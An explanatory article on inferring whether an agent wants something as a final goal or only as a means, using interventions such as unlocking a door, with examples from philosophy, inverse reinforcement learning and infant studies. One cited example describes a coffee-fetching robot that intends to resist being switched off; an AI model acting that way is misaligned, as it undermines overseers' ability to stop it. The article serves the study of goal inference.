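# Varying the environment to tell final goals from instrumental steps in observed behavior

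## What are final goals and instrumental steps, and why do they look alike?

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental step is something an agent does or seeks only because it leads to something else the agent wants. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, an animal or a machine. Final goals are also called terminal, ultimate or intrinsic goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains a related distinction between intrinsic value, which a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake," and extrinsic value, which is all other value. Those terms concern what is good, while final goals and instrumental steps concern what an agent wants, whether or not it is good.

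An observer trying to identify an agent's final goals often has little evidence besides the agent's actions, and in any one setting a final goal and an instrumental step can produce the same actions. One remedy is to change the environment so that the agent no longer needs the step, and see whether the agent still takes it. Psychologists have tried this on people, computer scientists have worked out how much the environment must vary, and AI researchers have begun to use the method on language models.

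*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the distinction with a shopping trip. Someone wants chocolate, and a supermarket a mile to the south sells it. To drive there, the shopper has to get into the car, which means opening the car door, which takes keys. The shopper pockets the keys, but then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the supermarket's chocolate. There is no longer any reason to drive there, get into the car or carry the keys, so the shopper puts the keys back and orders a chocolate pizza instead.

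The pizza matters because it shows that the wish for chocolate persists after the news and is redirected, while the wish for keys disappears within seconds. Each step was worth taking only because it led to the next, so a single fact about the end of the chain removed the reason for all of them.

People use the same verb for final goals and instrumental steps, saying that they want to save a sister's life and that they want to give her penicillin. Yudkowsky separates the two by attaching wants to complete outcomes and keeping them apart from beliefs about which action leads to which outcome. The outcomes have to be complete because a final goal can't be defined as whatever one wants regardless of its consequences. Almost nobody would save the sister if doing so would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, yet that doesn't make her life a mere means. In Yudkowsky's example, the sister's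 survival has a value of 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, so giving it has an expected value of 0.9, against 0.3 for withholding it. Penicillin has no value of its own and matters only because it changes her chance of survival. If her brother came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, even though his wants hadn't changed.

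A short reference page on the forum LessWrong describes the difference as one between local and nonlocal worth. We can usually judge the worth of a final goal, such as eating chocolate, from that event alone. The worth of an instrumental step depends on what comes after it. Adding up the worth of getting the keys, opening the car door and driving to get the chocolate would therefore count the same chocolate three times.

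An instrumental step is by definition wanted only as a means to something else, so anything also wanted for its own sake is a final goal. For example, someone who collects car keys has keys as a final goal, even when they also need keys to reach the shop.

### A key, a door and a treasure

In a smaller example, an agent stands in a hall where a key lies on a table. A locked door leads to a second room, which contains a treasure. The agent fetches the key, opens the door and takes the treasure.

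Researchers often study goals in small worlds like this. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), a human and a robot assistant move around a grid, where they may have to pick up colored keys and open doors of the same color to reach a gem. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a grid in which a door blocks the path to the goal square until the model has collected the key. They call the key an instrumental goal, meaning an intermediate task that the agent must complete to reach the main one.

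The agent in the hall may want only the treasure, or it may want the treasure and also like keys. While the door is locked, both hypotheses predict the same path, from the table to the door to the treasure, because the agent needs the key on the table to reach the treasure. An observer could watch it take this path many times without learning which hypothesis is true.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show the same puzzle on a grid with no lock. The agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also care, somewhat less, about a square y and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. In their grid, the agent moves the same way from every square in either case.

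The path does count against some hypotheses. An agent that wanted only the key would have no reason to go on once it had the key, so the walk to the second room suggests that something there matters to it. That something need not be a final goal either, since the agent may intend to sell the treasure. Yudkowsky gives a political example, in which a person who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may take a moment to notice that reducing crime is itself a means to human lives and happiness.

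An agent may even dislike an instrumental step it takes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may find the taste awful and choose them because she cares about her health and believes they are good for it.

### The terms of the formal models

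To say exactly how much the path leaves open, one needs a handful of terms from the theory of sequential decisions.

The environment consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take and where those actions lead. In the example, a state records where the agent stands, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. The environment does not include what the agent wants. Amin and Singh use the word this way, and it suits an observer who can rearrange a room but cannot change what the agent wants. Sutton and Barto (2018), however, treat reward as coming from the environment in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, because they study how a program learns a task that somebody else has set.

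Transition dynamics are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. Pushing at the locked door without the key leaves the agent in the hall with probability 1. With the key, the same push might open the door with probability 1, or with probability 0.95 if the lock sticks. An observer who unlocks the door beforehand changes these probabilities without changing what the agent wants.

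A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. Here, the agent might go to the table when it lacks the key, to the door when it has the key, and to the treasure when the door is open. A policy covers every state, including those the agent never visits, but an observer usually sees only the one path the agent took.

Reward is how much the agent wants a state or action for its own sake. If taking the treasure has reward 10 and everything else has reward 0, the agent has one final goal, which is to take the treasure.

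The discount factor, usually written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step the agent must wait. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it is one step away and 8.1 if it is two steps away.

Value is the reward of a state plus the discounted reward the agent expects to follow from it. For an agent that always chooses as well as it can, the value V of a state s is

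$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

Here r(s) is the reward of state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to the next state s′. The sum is the average value of what comes next under one action, and the maximum picks the action with the highest average. This is Bellman's equation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that covers both economics and machine learning, gives a slightly more general form, with a reward for each state-action pair.

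The equation is easiest to solve backward from the end. If fetching the key, opening the door and taking the treasure are one step each, the lock always works, and the story ends at the treasure, then the treasure has value 10, opening the door 9, picking up the key 8.1, and standing in the hall at the start 7.29. A second agent, for comparison, also gets a reward of 2 when it picks up the key.

| Moment | Wants the treasure: reward | Wants the treasure: value | Wants both: reward | Wants both: value |
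|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the hall, without the key | 0 | 7.29 | 0 | 9.09 |
| Picking up the key | 0 | 8.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| Opening the door | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Taking the treasure | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The rewards differ but the actions are the same, and this doesn't depend on the choice of 2. If staying in the hall forever earns 0, the agent sets out whenever picking up the key has positive value, which is true for any key reward above −8.1. The same path therefore fits an agent that loves keys, an agent that ignores them, and an agent that, like Alice with her vegetables, finds touching one nearly as bad as the treasure behind the door is good.

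The discount factor adds further uncertainty. Suppose picking up the key has a reward of −3, say for the effort. With γ = 0.9, picking it up has value −3 + 8.1 = 5.1, so the agent goes. With γ = 0.5, the value is −3 + 2.5 = −0.5, so the agent stays where it is. Both agents want the treasure equally and mind the effort equally, but the second is more impatient. An observer who did not know that could easily conclude that the second agent cares less about treasure.

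### Why behavior is a poor guide to reward

The central difficulty is that the observer wants to know an agent's reward, but the agent's behavior follows value. Sutton and Barto write that agents who decide well seek "states of highest value, not highest reward," because this earns them the most reward in the long run. A state with little or no reward can have high value because good things regularly follow it. Having the key is such a state, so an agent with any foresight will pursue it as steadily as if it were rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues make the same observation about people. A buyer's choice between two cars may depend on how well each will age, so it reflects some mixture of what the buyer likes now and what the buyer expects later, and an observer can't separate the two from the choice alone.

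Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward, or what it wants, from its behavior in a known environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts from a reward and learns by trial and error how to collect it. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the inverse problem and found a large set of reward functions for which the observed policy is optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is the same everywhere, so the agent has no reason to prefer any action and any behavior is consistent with that reward. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by rules of thumb, such as favoring the reward that makes the observed policy most clearly better than the alternatives.

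Economists have worked on much the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and one of their cases shows why it is useful to infer the reward even when the policy is easier to infer. Rawat and Rust report that Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and that the tax has varied so little that past behavior gives almost no direct evidence of what Danes would do under a lower one. So economists estimated what car owners want and computed how people with those wants would act under other tax rates. Knowing only the owners' policy under the old tax would not have been enough, because a policy is a response to one environment, while the owners' wants carry over to other environments if the economists estimated them correctly.

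Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, never changes a choice. Researchers therefore call a reward identifiable if the available behavior determines it except for differences that never affect any choice. The reward for the key is not identifiable from behavior with the door locked, because a treasure hunter and a key lover both fetch the key then and would act differently only if the door were open. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, in general, behavior in a single environment determines the reward only up to a term that can differ from state to state.

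Someone who mistakes a means for an end will keep supplying it after it has stopped being useful. For example, an assistant that thinks Alice likes vegetables will cook them more often, when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

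## When does the disappearance of a step show that it was only a means?

To find out why the agent in the hall fetches the key, an observer can unlock the door and watch what the agent does next. If it walks past the table and straight to the treasure, this suggests that it wanted the key only to get through the door. When an agent drops a step it no longer needs, the inference that the step was instrumental is called the disappearance argument. Unlocking the door is an intervention, a change the observer makes to the environment to see how the agent responds.

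Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. With the door locked, the agent fetches the key.
2. The observer unlocks the door, after which the key no longer helps the agent to get anything else it wants.
3. Everything else that bears on the choice stays the same. The agent wants what it wanted before, and fetching the key takes as much effort as before.
4. The agent knows that the door is open.
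5. In these circumstances, an agent that wanted the key for its own sake would still fetch it.
6. The agent leaves the key on the table.
7. Therefore, the agent wanted the key only as a means.

Premises 1 and 6 are observations. The argument needs premise 1 because an agent that had never touched the key might not want it at all. The other premises are assumptions, and premise 5 fails in ordinary cases. People often pass up things they like because getting them isn't worth the trouble.

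### The cost of the step

Suppose the key is worth 1 to the agent for its own sake, and fetching it costs 3 in effort. The instrumental gain is how much better the agent does at getting other things if it has the key. While the door is locked, this gain is 10, because the agent can't reach a treasure worth 10 without the key. Leaving discounting aside, the agent fetches the key if

$$\text{own worth} + \text{instrumental gain} > \text{cost}$$

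With the door locked, 1 + 10 is more than 3, so the agent goes to the table. Once the door is open, the agent can get the treasure without the key, so the gain falls to 0. Since 1 is less than 3, the agent leaves the key where it is, although it likes the key as much as before. The observer can conclude only that the key's own worth is below 3.

| Own worth of the key | Door locked, cost 3 | Door open, cost 3 | Door open, cost 0.5 |
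|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fetches it | leaves it | leaves it |
| 1 | fetches it | leaves it | fetches it |
| 4 | fetches it | fetches it | fetches it |

Opening the door distinguishes the agent that values the key at 4 from the agents that value it at 0 and 1. Those two behave alike until the observer moves the table close enough to reduce the effort of getting the key to 0.5. An observer therefore has to vary the effort as well as the need for the key. The agent in the example, which values the key itself at 1, will accept an effort of up to 1 when the door is open and up to 11 when it is locked. The difference between those two limits is the instrumental gain.

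In practice, an observer tries a few penalties for taking the key and gets a range for its value to the agent. An agent that refuses the key at a penalty of 0.01 values it at 0.01 or less, which is negligible for most purposes. A test with no penalty is less informative, because an agent with no interest in keys has no reason to refuse one. The penalty also includes everything the agent dislikes about the step, and effort may be the smallest part. A collector might leave a beautiful key on the table for fear of looking like a thief, even if the table were moved closer to reduce the effort.

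*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal test for whether an agent values something for itself. The observer cuts off all the effects that the thing has on anything further along, varies how it comes about, and checks whether the agent's policy still responds. The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of ending up on the opposite side. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right. If the mouse slipped to the opposite side with probability 0.75 instead, these figures would swap, and a mouse that knew this would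 set off to the left to land on the right.

The mouse evidently cares where it lands. To test whether it cares only because of the cheese, the observer makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position. A mouse that wants only cheese then stops adjusting to the ice. A mouse that also liked the right-hand square would keep adjusting, even if the preference were slight, because both directions take the same effort.

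### Three ways to remove the reason for a step

Unlocking the door lets the agent reach the treasure without going to the table. This is a good intervention partly because the agent still has something to do. If it skips the table but hurries to the treasure, the observer knows that it is still active and interested in the task.

The observer could instead change the lock so that getting the key no longer leads to the treasure. A treasure hunter will then leave the key alone and perhaps look for a crowbar, much as Yudkowsky's shopper turned to chocolate pizza. But if there is no other way in, the agent may do nothing, and the observer can't tell whether it has lost its only means or stopped wanting treasure.

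A third possibility is to give the agent the treasure at the start. It then has no reason to fetch the key, but it also has no reason to walk to the second room, even if the treasure was its final goal. Agents stop pursuing even final goals once they reach them. So when an agent stops doing something because it already has the result, this shows what the action was for, but not whether the agent wanted that result for its own sake.

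*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using interventions that guarantee an outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent if it too were guaranteed to produce that outcome. A gardener who waters plants to make them grow would have no reason to water them if they were sure to grow anyway. The definition also separates intended outcomes from side effects. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbor's car in the process. He would no longer want to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

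This definition covers means and ends alike. In another of their examples, a robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. It could skip any of these steps if that step were sure to happen anyway, so by this definition it intends all of them, as well as the coffee. For the same reason, an observer who hands the agent the key will see it stop going to the table whether it wants the key for its own sake or only as a means. To tell these two cases apart, the observer has to leave the key on the table but make it useless.

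### Changing what the agent believes

Interventions of this kind affect behavior through the agent's beliefs. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson include belief in their definition of an instrumental desire, quoted in Brunero's (2002) *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*. A person wants M solely as a means to E if they want both, and want M only because they believe that getting M will promote getting E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is a bar on Main Street. The desire and the belief together produce a further desire to go to Main Street.

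Convincing this person that the bar has closed will remove the desire to go there, whether or not it has closed. An observer can therefore often just tell the agent that the door is open instead of altering the environment. This is especially useful with people, because an observer can convince them that a benefit is gone even when no experimenter could actually remove it.

But a belief can produce a desire without sustaining it. The customer who first went to Main Street for the espresso may have grown fond enough of the bar to go even if the coffee were terrible. The encyclopedia counts a desire as instrumental if practical reasoning either produced or sustains it, so on a literal reading this customer's desire is still instrumental, though it no longer is by Sober and Wilson's definition. An observer who changes the belief learns only what sustains the desire now, which is what matters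 if the question is what the person now wants for its own sake.

Brunero describes another connection that a change of belief would miss. A daughter may want her father to be healthy because she believes that his health will make her mother happy. A son may want his father to be healthy and get a warm feeling from wanting this, without ever noticing the connection. If the daughter learns that her mother will be happy in any case, her reason is gone. The son has no corresponding belief to change. Sober and Wilson would call someone an egoist if his concern for others rested on such a reward, and they compare the case to an addict who helps people only because helping gets him heroin. Brunero replies that the addict believes in the connection and acts on it, while the son doesn't treat his concern as a means to anything. Brunero seems right, at least if an instrumental step is something an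 agent does or seeks *because* it leads to something else. The son's concern might still fade over the years if the warm feeling stopped. Its disappearance would show how he came to keep the desire, but he might have wanted his father's health for its own sake the whole time.

### Why persistence proves less

Suppose the agent keeps fetching the key at a cost of 3 after the door is open. Then the value it places on the key itself, plus whatever the key still helps it get, must exceed 3. The agent may value keys for their own sake, or it may know a dealer who pays 5 per key. Its behavior rules out only the idea that getting through the door was its whole reason for fetching the key.

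An agent that has the key as a final goal should still want it however many of its other uses the observer removes. If the other premises hold, a single refusal counts against the key being a final goal when taking the key would mean giving up almost nothing, but no number of acceptances can prove that it is one, since the key may always have a use the observer hasn't thought of. Daniel Batson's experiments on why people help others had this problem, because critics could always suggest another selfish benefit of helping.

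Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a murder plot to show how a simple version of the test fails when an agent has two ends. Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is going to have lunch with Sibella. In one version, Louis gains 50 units of utility from each death, and he would still plant the bomb if Rufus were about to die of a heart attack anyway or if the bomb couldn't harm Sibella. Someone who removes one reason at a time sees Louis persist both times and concludes, absurdly, that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead remove reasons together and look for the smallest set whose removal leaves him no motive to plant the bomb.

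Louis's choice also depends on how likely he thinks jail is. At 10%, his expected loss from jail is 20, and either death alone is worth that to him. At 30%, the expected loss is 60, so he needs both deaths to make the plan worthwhile, and removing his motive for either one stops him. An observer who removed only the motive to kill Rufus would see Louis give up the plot and might wrongly conclude that he had nothing against Sibella. This is the same mistake as concluding that the key was worth nothing because it wasn't worth 3.

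Ward and colleagues give an example of combined motives. A donor gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these benefits alone would be enough. She also gets the charity's newsletter as a side effect. Their full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that accounts for the gift, which includes all three benefits and leaves out the newsletter. But the number of possible sets grows quickly, from 7 for three candidate reasons to 1,023 for ten, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking every minimal set is infeasible.

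### When a mere means persists

An agent may also keep taking a step that it wants only as a means, most simply because it hasn't noticed the change. If the observer unlocks the door quietly, a treasure hunter will still fetch the key. Kenton and colleagues therefore require that the mouse be aware of any change to the ice or the cheese, which it might learn about over repeated trials. In the hall, the observer could watch what the agent does with the key. If it tries to turn the key in the lock, it probably didn't know the door was already unlocked.

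Some systems can't adapt when their environment changes. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, but this doesn't show that running the heater is a final goal. Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and the process that created it together as the agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. People may also persist out of habit, fetching a key every morning without asking whether they still need it.

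A third explanation is insurance. Suppose the agent doesn't value keys for their own sake but thinks there is a 40% chance that the door will lock again before it gets there. Taking the key then has an expected gain of 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is more than the 3 it loses by doing so, so the agent takes it. With these numbers, it will take the key whenever it puts the chance above 30%. An observer can remove this motive by taking the door off its hinges or otherwise convincing the agent that it won't need the key.

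Agents can also be wrong about their environment from the start. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, note that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia, and that someone who skids on an icy road may have been driving sensibly for the road they thought they were on. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person knows the real transition dynamics, so it can mistake a wrong belief for a strange want. Reddy and colleagues estimate the beliefs first. They watch a person carry out tasks whose rewards they already know, and assume that the person chooses action a in state s with probability

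$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

Here, Q is how good the action looks to the person, R is the known reward, and T is the person's belief about the transition dynamics. V is a smoothed version of a state's value, the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over all the actions in that state. The person is more likely to choose actions that look better, but sometimes chooses others. An algorithm searches for the T that makes the recorded actions most probable, and the researchers then use that T to infer what the person wants in a new task.

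One known task is not enough to infer what a person believes about the effects of their actions. If the person always heads for the same target, every move fits the belief that any action leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues reduce the problem by using several tasks, or by requiring the believed dynamics to stay close to the real ones. They tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The program could then help by estimating where a player expected a move to take the craft and choosing the move that would actually take it there.

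The method suits players with settled beliefs, and Reddy and colleagues assume that the beliefs don't change. But an observer who opens a locked door is trying to change the agent's belief about it, and an estimate of that belief made beforehand won't show whether the agent has noticed the change. Without separate evidence that it has, the observer can't tell an agent that thinks the door is still locked from one that wants keys for their own sake.

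### When a final goal disappears

The opposite error is to conclude that a step was only a means because it disappeared, when the agent also wanted it for its own sake. The agent may have dropped the step because it required too great a sacrifice, or because the agent was satiated. A walker who picks blackberries both to satisfy her hunger and to enjoy the taste for its own sake may ignore them after a large lunch. The lunch removed her need for food, but it also dulled her enjoyment of the taste, and by the next afternoon she may be picking them again on a full stomach. Opening the door in the hall avoids the risk of satiation, because it doesn't give the agent anything it might like about keys.

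An intervention can also change more than the observer meant it to. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4, a language model, would translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, but Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, or the mention of C-4 may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In both cases, premise 3 is false. A simple control would be to name C-4 without claiming to know the recipe. If GPT-4 refused then too, the claim probably wasn't what caused the first refusal.

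Premise 3 also fails if an agent's final goals change with its circumstances. Some philosophers think this can happen in a way that makes the distinction between means and ends less clear.

### Wanting something for itself, but only under certain conditions

Philosophers use a version of the disappearance argument to judge what is good. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore advised readers to ask which things they would judge good if those things existed "in absolute isolation." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore used this kind of thought experiment against the view that only pleasure is good. That view implies that a world containing only pleasure is better than a world with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. Moore found that implication absurd.

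The isolation test has two advantages over opening a door. It removes every use of a thing at once, so none can be overlooked. People also judge the thing in an imaginary world without having to obtain it, so even a value too small to justify the effort of getting it can affect their judgment. But the test depends on what people say about an imaginary case. Someone observing behavior can't put an agent in a universe that contains only a key, so they have to remove the key's uses one or a few at a time.

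Isolation may also remove too much. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers had confused two contrasts. One is between valuing something as an end and valuing it as a means. The other is between value a thing has in itself and value it gets from its relations to other things. If these are separate, a person can value a thing as an end *because of* its relations, including its usefulness. In Korsgaard's best-known example, people who want a mink coat won't swap it for a plastic parka, even if the parka is warmer, so they don't seem to want it merely to keep warm. But if people never felt the cold, nobody would care about coats at all.

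The coat is a problem for the disappearance argument because two reasonable interventions give opposite results. If the observer offers a better way to keep warm, the desire for the coat persists. If the observer removes the cold, the desire disappears, but it would be a mistake to infer that the coat was only ever a means. Tenen makes a similar point about family heirlooms, which people can value for their own sake but only under certain conditions.

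Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, argues that a thing's value as an end may even depend on its value as a means. One of Kagan's examples is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which declared slaves in the Confederacy free. The pen served its purpose long ago, but Kagan suggests that we could reasonably value its continued existence for its own sake because of what it once did. In this case, the desire for the pen continues after its use has ended. Considered in Moore's isolation, without that history, it would be an ordinary pen.

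A defender of the disappearance argument can reply that these examples misdescribe what people want as an end. Perhaps the coat's owner wants a whole state of affairs, such as going through a cold winter in a beautiful coat. Abolishing winter then removes part of the end itself, so it doesn't fairly test whether the coat was a means. This reply fits the idea that people's wants are for complete outcomes. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reject the corresponding reply about value. They hold that such states, if they have value at all, get it from the things involved in them, so a state that includes the coat would be valuable because the coat is.

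In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker defends the older view differently. If the pen has value as an end, it has that value because it was useful, and it was useful because the freedom it helped to bring about was good. The pen's value therefore depends on the value of something else, which value as an end is not supposed to do. Tucker concludes that the pen and the coat have sentimental value instead. This may settle how philosophers should classify the pen, but it matters less for predicting behavior. An owner with a sentimental attachment to a useless pen will still refuse to throw it away, while an observer who had classified it as a mere instrument would expect the owner to discard it.

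The formal models allow for wants like these, because reward can depend on the whole state, including whether the door is locked. An agent might value keys at 4 while there is a lock to open and at 0 otherwise. It would fetch the key when the door is locked and ignore it when the door is open, just like an agent that wants only the treasure. The observer can tell the two agents apart by leaving the door locked and opening a window into the second room. The agent that wants only the treasure will climb through the window, while the one that values working keys will first go to the table for the key.

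## What do obstacles and disturbances reveal about the aim of an action?

The window in the last example adds a route to the treasure, but an observer can also close routes. If the agent climbs through the window after the observer bricks up the doorway, and digs a tunnel after the observer boards up the window, then something in the second room matters to it, whether or not it also cares about doorways. Unlocking the door made a step unnecessary, but an obstacle blocks a step while the agent still needs what it would have achieved, so the agent's next move shows what the step was for.

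William James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, compares iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. When nothing is in the way, the filings fly straight to the magnet and Romeo heads straight for Juliet, so they move in much the same way. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card and never go around it. But if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way to her. As James puts it, "With the lover it is the end which is fixed."

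James's other pair is a stream of air bubbles and a frog, which both rise to the surface from the bottom of a container of water. If someone inverts a jar full of water over them, the bubbles collect under it and stay there, while the frog swims back down and escapes around the rim.

James took this flexibility as the mark of a mind, but some cases are awkward for that view. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. With that foot amputated, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere mechanism would not do this, since pulling one trigger of a shotgun doesn't fire the other barrel. James reports their argument without saying whether it succeeds. Whether or not the frog has a mind, the experiment shows that its movements depend more on getting rid of the acid than on using a particular leg.

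### What infants expect when an obstacle disappears

People seem to interpret movement this way before they can talk. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used habituation, in which infants watch one event repeatedly until they lose interest. The experimenter then shows them new events and times how long they look at each, assuming that infants look longer at what they didn't expect.

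*The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) describes an experiment in which infants watched a small circle repeatedly approach a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between them. The rectangle then disappeared, and the small circle either made the same jump over empty space or went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump.

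The infants had already seen the jump many times, so if they were only comparing movements, they should have found the straight path more novel. Instead, they seem to have understood the jump as a way to reach the large circle and expected it to stop once there was nothing to jump over. An observer in the hall likewise looks for an unneeded step to disappear after unlocking the door.

A preference for watching jumps can't explain the result. A control group saw the same jumps while the rectangle stood out of the way, so the small circle had nothing to clear. These infants did not look longer at the jump in the test, though a preference for jumps would have affected them too.

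A small experiment in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) found a similar pattern. One character cleared an obstacle from another's path, and the second then either went straight to its goal or took a needless detour. The 24 infants, all 12 months old, looked longer at the detour. The Bayes factor was about 324, meaning the data were about 324 times as probable if infants look longer at needless detours as they are if infants don't.

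Infants also seem to take danger into account. In *Dangerous Ground* (2022), one-year-olds looked for an average of 22.35 seconds when an agent chose to jump a deep trench, compared with 17.55 seconds when it chose a shallower one. When a lifeless object appeared above the trenches, the infants showed no significant preference for either, so the deep trench wasn't simply more interesting.

A related finding about imitation is in dispute. Gergely, Bekkering and Király reported in 2002 that 14-month-olds copied an adult's unusual action only if the adult had chosen it freely, and not if circumstances seemed to have forced it. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, changed how eye-catching the surrounding objects were and got the opposite pattern. They concluded that distraction explains the imitation better than a grasp of rational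 action does. Their experiment did not test the jumping circle, but it shows how easily a simpler process in infants can be mistaken for reasoning about purposes.

Csibra and Gergely think that infants can interpret the jump without crediting the small circle with desires or beliefs. An infant can relate the jump to the obstacle and the large circle, and expect the small circle to take the best route available. This works only while the agent knows its surroundings, and Csibra and Gergely suggest that children start to attribute beliefs partly to make sense of agents that are mistaken about their surroundings.

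### How adults judge a path around a wall

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, studied the same kind of inference in adults and built models precise enough to predict their answers. Sixteen people watched a dot, described as an alien, move across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high toward one of three goals. Goal A was in the upper right corner, goal B was in the lower right, and the position of goal C varied. A wall rose from the bottom edge, and in some layouts it had a gap that the alien could pass through. The researchers also varied the alien's path, making 99 animations in all. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

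When the alien went around a solid wall, participants thought A and B were about equally likely goals. They thought B was less likely if the alien took the same path around a wall with a gap, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

Baker and colleagues describe this reasoning with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, environment}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

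The left side is the probability of a goal after the observer has seen the actions. It is proportional to the probability of those actions if the agent had that goal, multiplied by the probability of the goal beforehand. The models assume that agents usually take efficient routes but sometimes take poor ones.

Suppose, ignoring C, that A and B are equally likely at the start. If the wall is solid, a detour leaves the odds even because the alien has to go around to reach either goal. Now suppose the wall has a gap, and an alien heading for A goes around with probability 0.9, while one heading for B does so with probability 0.3. The detour is now informative, but only because the alien could have gone through the gap instead. After seeing it, the probability of A is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

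Baker and colleagues compared four models in three experiments. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a whole path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths to a single visible goal and predicted how the same alien would travel from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgments, where 1 is a perfect match.

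| What the model assumes | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change along the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, possibly with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The alien wants whatever it last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the crude rule in the last row did almost as well as the best model, because an alien's latest move usually points toward its goal. The rule failed on a small set of animations in which the latest move fit A and B equally well. Participants, who remembered that the alien had ignored the gap, rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule's ratings for the two were nearly equal.

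The third experiment comes closest to the problem of the key and the treasure, because it tested when people think that an agent means to stop somewhere on its way. If the path bent only enough to clear a wall, participants attributed the bend to the wall and expected a direct route next time. If the alien went out of its way to pass through a particular square, they expected it to do so again. They became more confident when the alien did this from several starting points and when the detours were longer. Baker and colleagues compare this to someone who passes the same spot on the way home from work, from a doctor's appointment and from a meeting across town.

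An observer can explain any path perfectly by assuming enough stops along it, and so needs some reason not to assume them. In the model, each extra stop lowers a hypothesis's prior probability, and only a detour that would be very unlikely without the stop outweighs that penalty.

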